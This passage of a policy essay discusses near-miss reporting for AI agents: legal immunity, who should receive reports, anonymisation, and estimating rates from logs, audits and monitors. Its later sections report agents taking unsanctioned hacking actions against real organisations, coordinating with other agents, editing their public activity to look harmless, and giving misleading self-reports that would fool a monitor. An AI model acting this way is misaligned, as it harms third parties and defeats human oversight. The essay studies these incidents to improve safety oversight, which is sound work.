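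A whistleblower law also has a different purpose from a near-miss system. It protects someone who reports, often against her employer's wishes, that she thinks the employer is doing something dangerous. Most near-miss reports would describe ordinary mistakes that nobody had tried to hide. An engineer may be reluctant to report such a mistake through a whistleblower channel, because she would seem to be accusing her company of wrongdoing.

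### Should a developer get immunity?

The main objection to copying aviation is that immunity for a pilot protects one person who made a mistake, while immunity for a developer could protect a company that profited from the risk. A pilot gains nothing by descending too low, and she would be in any crash herself. A company may save money by launching an agent without an important safeguard, and other people may bear most of the harm.

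Immunity could reward a developer for launching an agent without a safeguard. Suppose, hypothetically, that a filter for destructive commands costs $3 million to build, the fine for launching without one is $10 million, and the chance of getting caught is one in two. The expected fine is $5 million, so building the filter is cheaper. But if the developer could cancel the fine by reporting its first near miss, it would save $3 million by launching without the filter and filing the report.

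Justin Philip Flores, the reader who described the ROME case, thinks it would be hard to persuade lawmakers to give AI providers immunity after the summer's escapes. He also points out that air traffic controllers can often see a pilot's mistake without a report, which gives the pilot a reason to want a waiver. A developer that is the only witness to its own near miss can avoid a fine by keeping quiet, so even generous immunity might bring in few reports.

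The ASRS waiver excludes deliberate violations, so a developer that knowingly launched an agent without a required filter would not qualify under the same terms. This exclusion answers much of the objection, but it also means that a waiver for companies would cover less, because many of the choices that make an agent dangerous, such as its permissions and launch date, are deliberate.

The simplest answer is to protect individuals but not companies. The European aviation rules define a reporter as a natural person, not a company. Under a similar rule for agents, the retailer's engineer could report without fear of dismissal, while the retailer would remain liable for any harm. However, companies control the logs. The engineer can describe what she remembers, but she may have no right to send the receiving body the commands that would show why the agent went wrong, and the retailer has little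 reason to let her if it has no protection of its own.

A second reply is to protect companies too, but withdraw the protection if somebody was harmed or the company was reckless. The European rules do not protect wilful misconduct, or a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" that also involves a profound failure of professional responsibility. Wei and Heim find that researchers generally agree that reporting one's own near miss should not lead to punishment, since nobody was harmed.

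The exclusion for recklessness matters more than the one for harm. The supplier's limit of 50, which the retailer had not set, determined whether the agent's request went through. A company that ignores warnings is equally careless whether or not harm follows. But its lawyers can't know in advance whether an investigator will call its conduct reckless, so they may advise against reporting in the cases where the safeguards were worst.

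The third reply is to make developers report serious near misses and give them a limited safe harbour in return. Nobody could use the report itself as evidence against the developer, but an authority could still prove a violation from the logs. In the filter example, the developer could no longer cancel the $10 million fine by filing a report. If it hid the near miss, it would lose the safe harbour and face a further penalty.

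European aviation already works somewhat like this. Certain people must report certain events, and they keep their protection if they do. According to the regulation's introductory text, a person mentioned in someone else's report should lose that protection if they were obliged to report the same event and intentionally didn't. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) takes European aviation as evidence that a duty to report is compatible with not punishing the reporter, and suggests a similar approach for the EU's AI Act.

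The rule would need careful drafting, because companies look for loopholes. Some American states once exempted stolen data from their breach-reporting rules if it was encrypted. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari showing that companies then failed to report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. Similarly, exempting near misses inside a "test environment" could lead developers to call almost anything a test.

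The third approach looks best for serious near misses at developers, because it gives companies some reason to be candid without removing the penalty for a risk they chose to take. It would be excessive for ordinary near misses like the one with the retailer's orders, where protecting the engineer and keeping her report confidential is probably enough.

### Who should receive the reports?

A neutral public agency is the option closest to ASRS. An agency with no power to punish is easier to trust. Wei and Heim add that an agency without regulatory duties has less to lose from reports than a regulator, which may prefer not to attract ones that suggest it has been doing its job badly.

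Neutrality isn't enough to attract reports, though. NASA also runs C3RS, the railway system, but few railways joined. According to Wei and Heim, some withdrew because they thought it didn't work. They also note that some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes depend on labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. Pilots' organisations vouched for ASRS, and an agency that received AI reports would need someone else engineers trusted to vouch for it.

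A public agency also has to protect reports from public records requests. NASA received such a request for its pilot survey. An AI agency should have a clear exemption, like the one in the hospital law, before it accepts its first report, because people can't judge the risk of reporting until the exemption is settled.

The United States could instead run an incident hub at a standards agency. A federal advisory committee has recommended using reports of adverse events to monitor emerging AI risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) builds on that recommendation, arguing that such reporting can reveal harms regulators did not know to look for. It also says the cost would be fairly low, because companies need to file only when something happens and can supply more documents for more serious events. That estimate covers paperwork, however, and potential reporters worry most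 about lawsuits and lost customers.

NIST would be the natural choice to run an American hub, since federal guidance already asks organisations to send it information about near misses. It also develops technical standards, so it could write definitions that other bodies adopt. Common definitions would help, judging by American cybersecurity, where Wei and Heim count at least 45 reporting requirements across 22 federal agencies, including some duplicate requirements.

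But the same guidance directs near-miss information to the NSA, an intelligence agency, and the White House has called disclosure of AI incidents a national security duty. An engineer might reasonably doubt that her report would stay with the standards writers at NIST. A law could bar NIST from passing identifiable reports to other agencies, as rules keep ASRS reports away from the FAA.

An industry exchange such as SAFE can start sooner and draw on engineers who understand the systems. Its main weakness is that companies with a stake in the results would control it. Accascina, a former United Nations official and licensed pilot, focuses on this problem. He once flew into restricted airspace in California because he misheard a controller. Another radio call had drowned out part of the message, and he thought he heard "you are cleared" when the controller had told him to remain clear. He reported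 the incident to ASRS because NASA had no power to punish him and no commercial interest in what he said.

Accascina found no comparable institution in the SAFE proposal, which would admit governments and standards bodies only as "non-controlling observers". He wants public-interest institutions, such as the OECD and United Nations bodies, to help define the categories, design the tests and distribute the lessons. He doesn't want governments to run the exchange or read its confidential reports.

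He thinks this has to happen early, because a pilot phase will lock in the categories and working habits. He cites the precedent of internet names and addresses, whose management the United States began to hand to a private body in 1998. Disputes over that body's international legitimacy took until 2016 to resolve.

His rule for disclosure is "reports confidential, lessons public". Exceptions would have to be narrow, documented, open to review and temporary. The company involved could correct mistakes and point out specific dangers, but it could not decide alone whether to publish. The closest model is ASRS's newsletter, which anyone can read. Many people who run agents will never belong to SAFE, so if only members saw its lessons, outsiders would repeat mistakes that members already understood.

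The rule needs an exception for security flaws that attackers could still exploit. Wei and Heim warn that sharing information about such flaws carries risks, whereas people need to know about safety hazards to learn from them. If an agent escaped through an unknown flaw in widely used software, the exchange should wait to share the report until the software's maker had fixed the flaw. It could immediately share the lesson from the 4,000 orders, which is to limit how many records an agent can change at once.

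Flores asked what leverage SAFE would have over companies that can keep silent. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least offer a common system of record, though this gives those companies no new reason to report.

### Hiding a developer when there are only a few

Publishing lessons without exposing the people involved is harder in AI than in aviation. There are many airline pilots, and many airlines fly the same aircraft, but only a handful of developers build most frontier models. If a published report mentions an unusual tool, a launch date or an agent's distinctive phrasing, specialists may be able to guess the model and therefore the company.

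European aviation law would not solve this problem, because its definition of de-identified information requires removing only personal data, such as names and addresses. That can protect a pilot while leaving the airline recognisable. Staff at an AI developer may also know which six people were monitoring a particular training run, so removing the reporter's name might not hide her from her manager. She would still need the ban on retaliation in case she was identified.

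Even a few published details can make a report identifiable. Suppose that a receiving body gets 600 reports in a year and publishes four facts about each one: the developer (one of 5), the type of near miss (one of 6), the industry (one of 4) and the month. That gives 5 × 6 × 4 × 12 = 1,440 possible combinations. If the reports were spread across them at random, about two in three would be the only report with their combination. Someone who knew roughly when a near miss had happened, and at what kind of company, could probably find the report.

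Publishing only the developer and the type leaves 30 combinations with an average of 20 reports each. That hides individual events much better, but readers can see how many reports each developer had. If the body publishes the type and industry instead, there are 24 combinations with an average of 25 reports each. Readers then can't compare developers, and a retailer can't learn whether the model it uses has a known problem.

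Pustozerova and colleagues recommend standard categories broad enough for each to contain enough reports, and would avoid narrative text. This would protect companies but also remove much of what makes ASRS reports useful. An entry such as "An agent attempted an unauthorised change" would reveal almost nothing about the retailer. A fuller account, such as "The agent misread a filter for test orders and tried to cancel all of them, and the supplier's limit on bulk changes stopped it", would let another engineer check her own filters, but it might also let the supplier's other customers guess who was involved.

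Totals can also reveal secrets. If only two developers reported sandbox escapes in a quarter and the exchange published a total of nine, a developer that had reported four would know that its rival had reported five. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that a competitor could file reports designed to reveal information about someone else's. For example, if an exchange published a category only when it contained at least five reports, a competitor could file four false ones and see whether the category appeared. If it did, someone else must have reported at least one such event.

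A standard defence is to add a small random number to each published total, so that nobody can work backwards to a single report. An error of three in either direction hardly matters in a total of 400, but it makes a total of two almost meaningless. The rarest near misses, which may include the most dangerous, would therefore be the hardest to publish safely.

The receiving body can reduce the conflict by giving different readers different amounts of detail. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest varying the detail according to whether the report is for the public, a court or people trying to reproduce the event. Analysts might see the whole account, and the model's developer might see enough to fix the problem. The public could read a short lesson some months later, once the analysts had combined several similar cases. Reporters would still have to trust the analysts, as pilots trust NASA's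 analysts for the few days NASA holds their names before returning them.

Another option is to promise anonymity only to individuals, not to developers. Retailers and other customers would then learn which models had which problems, and nobody would rely on anonymity that specialists could break. But developers might report much less if every report named them. Pustozerova and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a case where concern about exposing intellectual property led to under-reporting. If a developer's own staff report a near miss, the receiving body would probably have to omit the company's name from what it publishes and warn the company that some readers may guess it.

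## Could agents' logs supply the missing denominator?

Protecting reporters may bring in more reports, but it can't show how many near misses went unreported or how many sessions had none. Agents' logs could help with both, because the software that runs an agent can automatically record every tool call in every session. A company can then count the uneventful sessions and search for near misses that nobody noticed. Airlines copy similar data from flight recorders after routine flights, but those data don't show what the crew was trying to do. An agent's log can include its instructions and the reasoning it wrote down before acting.

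A company with good logs could therefore estimate a near-miss rate for its own agents, if people also check a random sample of sessions. Nobody can yet do this for agents in general, because the logs are scattered among companies and users who rarely publish anything from them.

### What a log should contain

When the developer refused to let an agent delete her client's photographs, her tool could have recorded her request, the folder names the agent read, the deletion command and her refusal. Ezell and colleagues want agent developers to keep such activity logs, along with documentation of the system and information about its tools, and to give it all to investigators on request.

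A log also has to show what the model received, not only what the tools produced. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it doesn't see all the error messages in the terminal. If the log held only the terminal's full output, the agent would appear to have ignored the errors.

### The same near misses, four different rates

Sessions are the obvious unit of exposure, but a rate per session can mislead if the sessions change. In an invented example, a company runs a million sessions a year and gives its agents longer tasks in the second year. Near misses involving data loss rise from 120 to 240, so the rate per session doubles, but the longer tasks could explain the increase.

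| Unit of exposure | Amount, year 1 | Amount, year 2 | Rate, year 1 | Rate, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.2 per 10,000 | 2.4 per 10,000 |
| Agent-hours | 60,000 | 240,000 | 2 per 1,000 | 1 per 1,000 |
| Tool calls | 20 million | 60 million | 6 per million | 4 per million |
| Actions able to destroy data | 160,000 | 240,000 | 7.5 per 10,000 | 10 per 10,000 |

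The rate doubled per session, halved per hour, fell by a third per tool call and rose by a third per destructive action. All four figures are correct. A manager deciding whether to assign the longer tasks needs the rate per session, because it measures the risk of each assignment. An engineer who wants to know whether agents have become more careful with deletions needs the rate per destructive action. Agent-hours are probably the least useful unit, since a faster model does the same work in less time and an agent can start several helpers that work at once.

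Developers can't always choose the unit they want. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that the company can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent, but can't reliably tell which requests from its customers' agents belong to the same session, so it studied those agents' individual tool calls. In a random sample of 998,481 calls, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Dividing the number of near misses involving irreversible actions by those calls alone would give a rate 125 times as high as dividing it by all calls.

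The 0.8% is Claude's estimate, and privacy constraints prevented Anthropic's staff from checking it against the underlying data. Some of the actions may also not have been real. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades that agents ordered went through, and it believes that many apparent data thefts were tests. A monitor that counted tests as near misses would inflate the rate.

### Ten runs out of 122

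Tests have a known denominator, because the testers decide how many runs to start. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with agents built on seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs (8%). The actions included the attempt to get malicious code into a public software project.

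That is not a failure rate for agents in ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the exercise as unsolvable unless it exceeded its limits.

The 8% also depends heavily on how often AISI ran each model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs combined. More runs of Mythos 5 would probably have raised the overall figure.

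The runs also weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it left. One bad run could therefore make another more likely, so the usual margin of error would make the 8% look more certain than it is. Counting actions instead of runs doesn't help much, because most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

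AISI discovered all this only because its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving one test system. Staff then searched the transcripts of all the runs, with software and by hand. AISI had the denominator from the start, but it had no monitor designed to watch the exercise in progress. If the security team had not noticed the traffic, AISI might have counted no unsanctioned actions.

### What Anthropic found in its old logs

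After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the three breaches it found took place in six of those runs, all of them hacking tests. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

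Staff began the review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day, although the earliest dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything, so they could not have filed a voluntary report, however well the law protected them.

The search missed a fourth incident, which went unnoticed from January until August. Staff found it in another set of tests with internet access while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Anthropic (2026) then ran a much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

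These searches yield very different rates. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while seven out of 481 million, after adding the January run, is about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower mainly because the wider search included training runs, tests unrelated to hacking and other transcripts in which such a breach was much less likely. The best denominator for judging how the models behave when a test accidentally exposes them to real systems would be the number of hacking tests in which the connection was open.

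Neither figure is a near-miss rate. A search for breaches at least as bad as the four known ones leaves out cases where a model tried and failed to enter a real system.

Logs also let investigators return to a chosen moment and run the model again from there, which no airline can do with a pilot. One of Anthropic's models had stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real. When Anthropic reran it, the model usually carried on attacking, so the better outcome may have been luck. Reruns could help investigators weight near misses, as nuclear regulators do, because they suggest how often the same situation would have ended badly.

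But a rerun happens in a simulation, and a model may act differently if it suspects this. Anthropic also built an artificial exercise that a model could solve only by exceeding its permitted limits. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action there about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Those percentages can be used to compare models in that exercise, but they don't measure how often agents meet such a situation at work.

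### Reading a random sample of sessions

A random audit can find both internet access and false claims of finished work, because reviewers read whole sessions without deciding beforehand what kind of failure to look for. A search for signs of internet access will miss the false claims.

Suppose a company picks 2,000 of its 1,000,000 sessions at random, and reviewers find 4 near misses. That rate of one in 500 implies about 2,000 near misses in all, but with so few found, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 545 to 5,120. If staff filed 100 reports about the same million sessions, the reporting probability is about 100 ÷ 2,000, or 5%, with a range of about 2% to 18%.

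The estimate is imprecise, but even the bottom of the interval is more than five times the number of reports, so most near misses went unreported. An audit ten times as large that found 40 near misses would give the same estimate with a narrower interval of about 1,430 to 2,720. Even if an audit of 2,000 sessions found none, there could still be up to about 1,500 in the full million.

Reading sessions is expensive, so the company may want to concentrate on the riskier ones, which won't bias the estimate if it knows each session's chance of selection. Suppose 50,000 sessions contain a deletion command. Reviewers could read one in 50 of those and one in 1,000 of the rest, or 1,950 sessions in total. Each near miss in a session with a deletion command would count as 50, and each one elsewhere would count as 1,000. The estimate for sessions with deletion commands would be fairly precise, but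 the estimate for the rest would be less so, because a single near miss there would add 1,000 to the total.

An audit can also show which types of near miss staff fail to report, as the reviews of patients' records did in hospitals. NAOMS, a survey of pilots, was also designed to estimate rates from a random sample, but it relied on pilots' memories. Reviewers with logs rely much less on memory, although they can still overlook a near miss or disagree about what counts as one.

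### Comparing monitors with reports

A company can also estimate what it is missing by comparing two incomplete lists. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some animals and then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. For near misses, the calculation is:

**estimated total = found by monitors × reported by people ÷ found by both**

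Suppose monitors find 80 near misses, people report 50, and 20 appear on both lists. People then reported a quarter of the near misses that monitors found. If their 50 reports are also a quarter of all near misses, the total is 200. The two lists together contain 110 different near misses, so another 90 would be on neither list. Chance alone would make the estimate uncertain, with a range of roughly 140 to 250.

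The method assumes that people are no more likely to report a near miss that the monitors catch than one they miss. That is doubtful, because an attempt to delete a whole database is conspicuous to everyone. The same lists could arise from a much larger total:

| | Conspicuous near misses | Quiet near misses | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number that happened | 50 | 500 | 550 |
| Found by monitors | 30 | 50 | 80 |
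| Reported by people | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Found by both | 18 | 2 | 20 |

Within each type, the monitors and the people catch near misses independently. But they each catch 60% of the conspicuous ones and at most 10% of the quiet ones, so almost all the near misses caught by both are conspicuous. The formula still gives an estimate of 200 near misses, although 550 happened. Applying it to each type separately would give the right answer if the company could sort its near misses correctly.

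The estimate can also be too high. If monitors mostly catch forbidden commands and people mostly report false claims of finished work, few near misses will appear on both lists, which inflates the estimate. Failing to recognise matching entries also inflates it. If analysts missed 5 of the 20 matches, the estimate would rise from 200 to 267. A report form that automatically attached the session's number would prevent most of these missed matches.

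### Why logs still need human reports

Monitors miss a lot, since people had to report 38.3% of the cloud-service incidents in the study that Sidhu and colleagues cite. That figure covers only incidents that somebody caught, so it doesn't show how many went unnoticed. It also may not apply to agents, whose failures can be quite different from those of a cloud service. Sidhu and colleagues add that when harm is spread thinly across many people, companies may be unable to detect it without reports from those affected.

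A log can also record an event without showing why it mattered. The log of the developer's session would contain a refused deletion, but it might not show that the folder held the only copy of the photographs. People stop agents for many harmless reasons. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 500,000 user interruptions of Claude Code. In 32% the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. Counting every interruption as a near miss would produce a large and fairly meaningless number. Asking the user a short question at the moment of refusal, such as "Would this have caused damage?", would make the log much more useful.

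Even a fairly accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when near misses are rare. In Claude Code's automatic mode, software checks the agent's actions so the user doesn't have to approve each one. According to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, Anthropic's own tests found that this check missed 17% of real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went too far, and wrongly flagged 0.4% of ordinary ones.

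Suppose 100 out of a million actions are overeager. At those error rates, the check would catch 83 of them and also flag about 4,000 harmless actions, so only one alert in 49 would be correct. An analyst could subtract the expected false alarms and then correct for the missed cases, but a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate would greatly change her estimate. If she assumed 0.39% instead of 0.4%, she would estimate about 220 overeager actions instead of 100. She would do better to have people check the alerts, or a random sample of them.

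### Can agents report on themselves?

Companies could ask agents to report their own near misses, but an agent's account is weak evidence of what happened. Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers when Anthropic questioned it about its breach. It admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its response. Its written reasoning during the breach repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation and would have misled one of Anthropic's newer monitors into ignoring the case.

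Anthropic's investigators made a similar mistake. In July they judged the breaches closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour, partly because Claude had written that it was in a simulation. They later concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and that they should not have made such strong claims based solely on what it said.

Training may make the problem worse. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding certain results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. Eurasia Review therefore calls for records that the agent cannot rewrite. An agent in AISI's exercise did edit its earlier public activity to look harmless after someone challenged it. Agents' reports could still help reviewers decide which sessions to read first, but reviewers should count a near miss only if the log or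 a witness confirms it.

### Estimating exposure without logs

People who can't see the logs have to use a proxy for exposure, a public number that should rise and fall with it. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this for self-driving cars and deepfakes in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. For cars they had a good measure, because California publishes the number of miles that companies drive autonomously. For deepfakes they counted the GitHub stars (user bookmarks) of eight popular tools, halving each star's weight every two years to allow for people who stop using a tool.

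Miles driven measure exposure directly, but stars are a poor measure of software usage because people may star software they never use, and heavy users may never star it. Stars for agent software would have the same weakness. For frontier AI, Trout and colleagues divide a broader index of incidents by a broader index of usage, and they acknowledge biases in both.

Abraham and colleagues also corrected for late reports. Incidents involving self-driving cars took an average of 170 days to enter the AI Incident Database, so recent months look safer than they were. They used past delays to estimate how many reports were still to come. If 40% of incidents normally reach the database within three months, and it holds 20 incidents from three months ago, the eventual total is probably about 50.

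Logs need the same correction for delay. Anthropic, for example, found its January incident only in August. But past delays can't be used to estimate how many events are never discovered, and they become a poor guide if reporting habits change. Even after their corrections, Abraham and colleagues judged such models inadequate on their own for determining risk. They recommend that experts use the results to classify a type of failure broadly, for example as rare or rapidly expanding, rather than to calculate an exact rate.

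When part of the data is missing, an analyst can calculate bounds instead of a single estimate. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) suggests doing this for incident databases, using a method by the economist Charles Manski. Suppose a company monitors 100,000 of its million sessions and finds near misses in 50 of them. With no assumptions about the other 900,000, the total number of sessions with a near miss could be anywhere from 50 to 900,050, a range too wide to be useful. If the company assumes that the unmonitored sessions have between one and five times the monitored rate, the range narrows to between 500 and 2,300. Readers who think that assumption is too optimistic can replace it with their own.

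One of Srivastava and Sah's calculations shows how wrong an estimate can be without a denominator. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. They assume that the firm could have lost at most about $500 million and that a failure had a 90% chance of causing harm. From this they infer a 98% chance that deploying the software would fail. One disaster can't support that figure. If, hypothetically, the firm had deployed software 200 times before without a serious failure, the estimate would be closer to 0.5%.

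### Who can read the logs?

Most logs are private, and companies have little reason to publish a near-miss rate that makes their agents look dangerous. METR's agreement with Anthropic shows that outside access is possible. It covers transcripts from before and after the breaches and lets employees share confidential information. However, Anthropic granted this access after serious incidents, and the initial agreement lasts only eight weeks. Measuring a near-miss rate routinely would require regular access. An outside auditor could choose a random sample of logs, read it on the company's premises and publish only the totals.

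Even a company willing to share its agents' logs has to protect its users' privacy, since the logs can contain emails, source code and medical records. Sidhu and colleagues warn that removing names may not be enough. When Anthropic studied its customers' agents, it grouped similar actions and left out groups with too few actions or customers. This protects individuals but tends to hide rare events, as does adding random numbers to published totals.

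The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download the model and run an agent on a personal computer without leaving a log that the developer can see. Matias and Zhang point out that this makes it harder for the developer to observe incidents, so they want reporting to cover the whole chain of companies and people who deploy the model. The user may have a complete log, or may have turned logging off to save space.

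Download counts are a poor substitute for session counts, because one copy might run thousands of sessions and another none. People who run agents locally may also give them wider permissions than a company would, so analysts can't assume that a company's near-miss rate applies to locally run agents. For these agents, user reports may be the only evidence.
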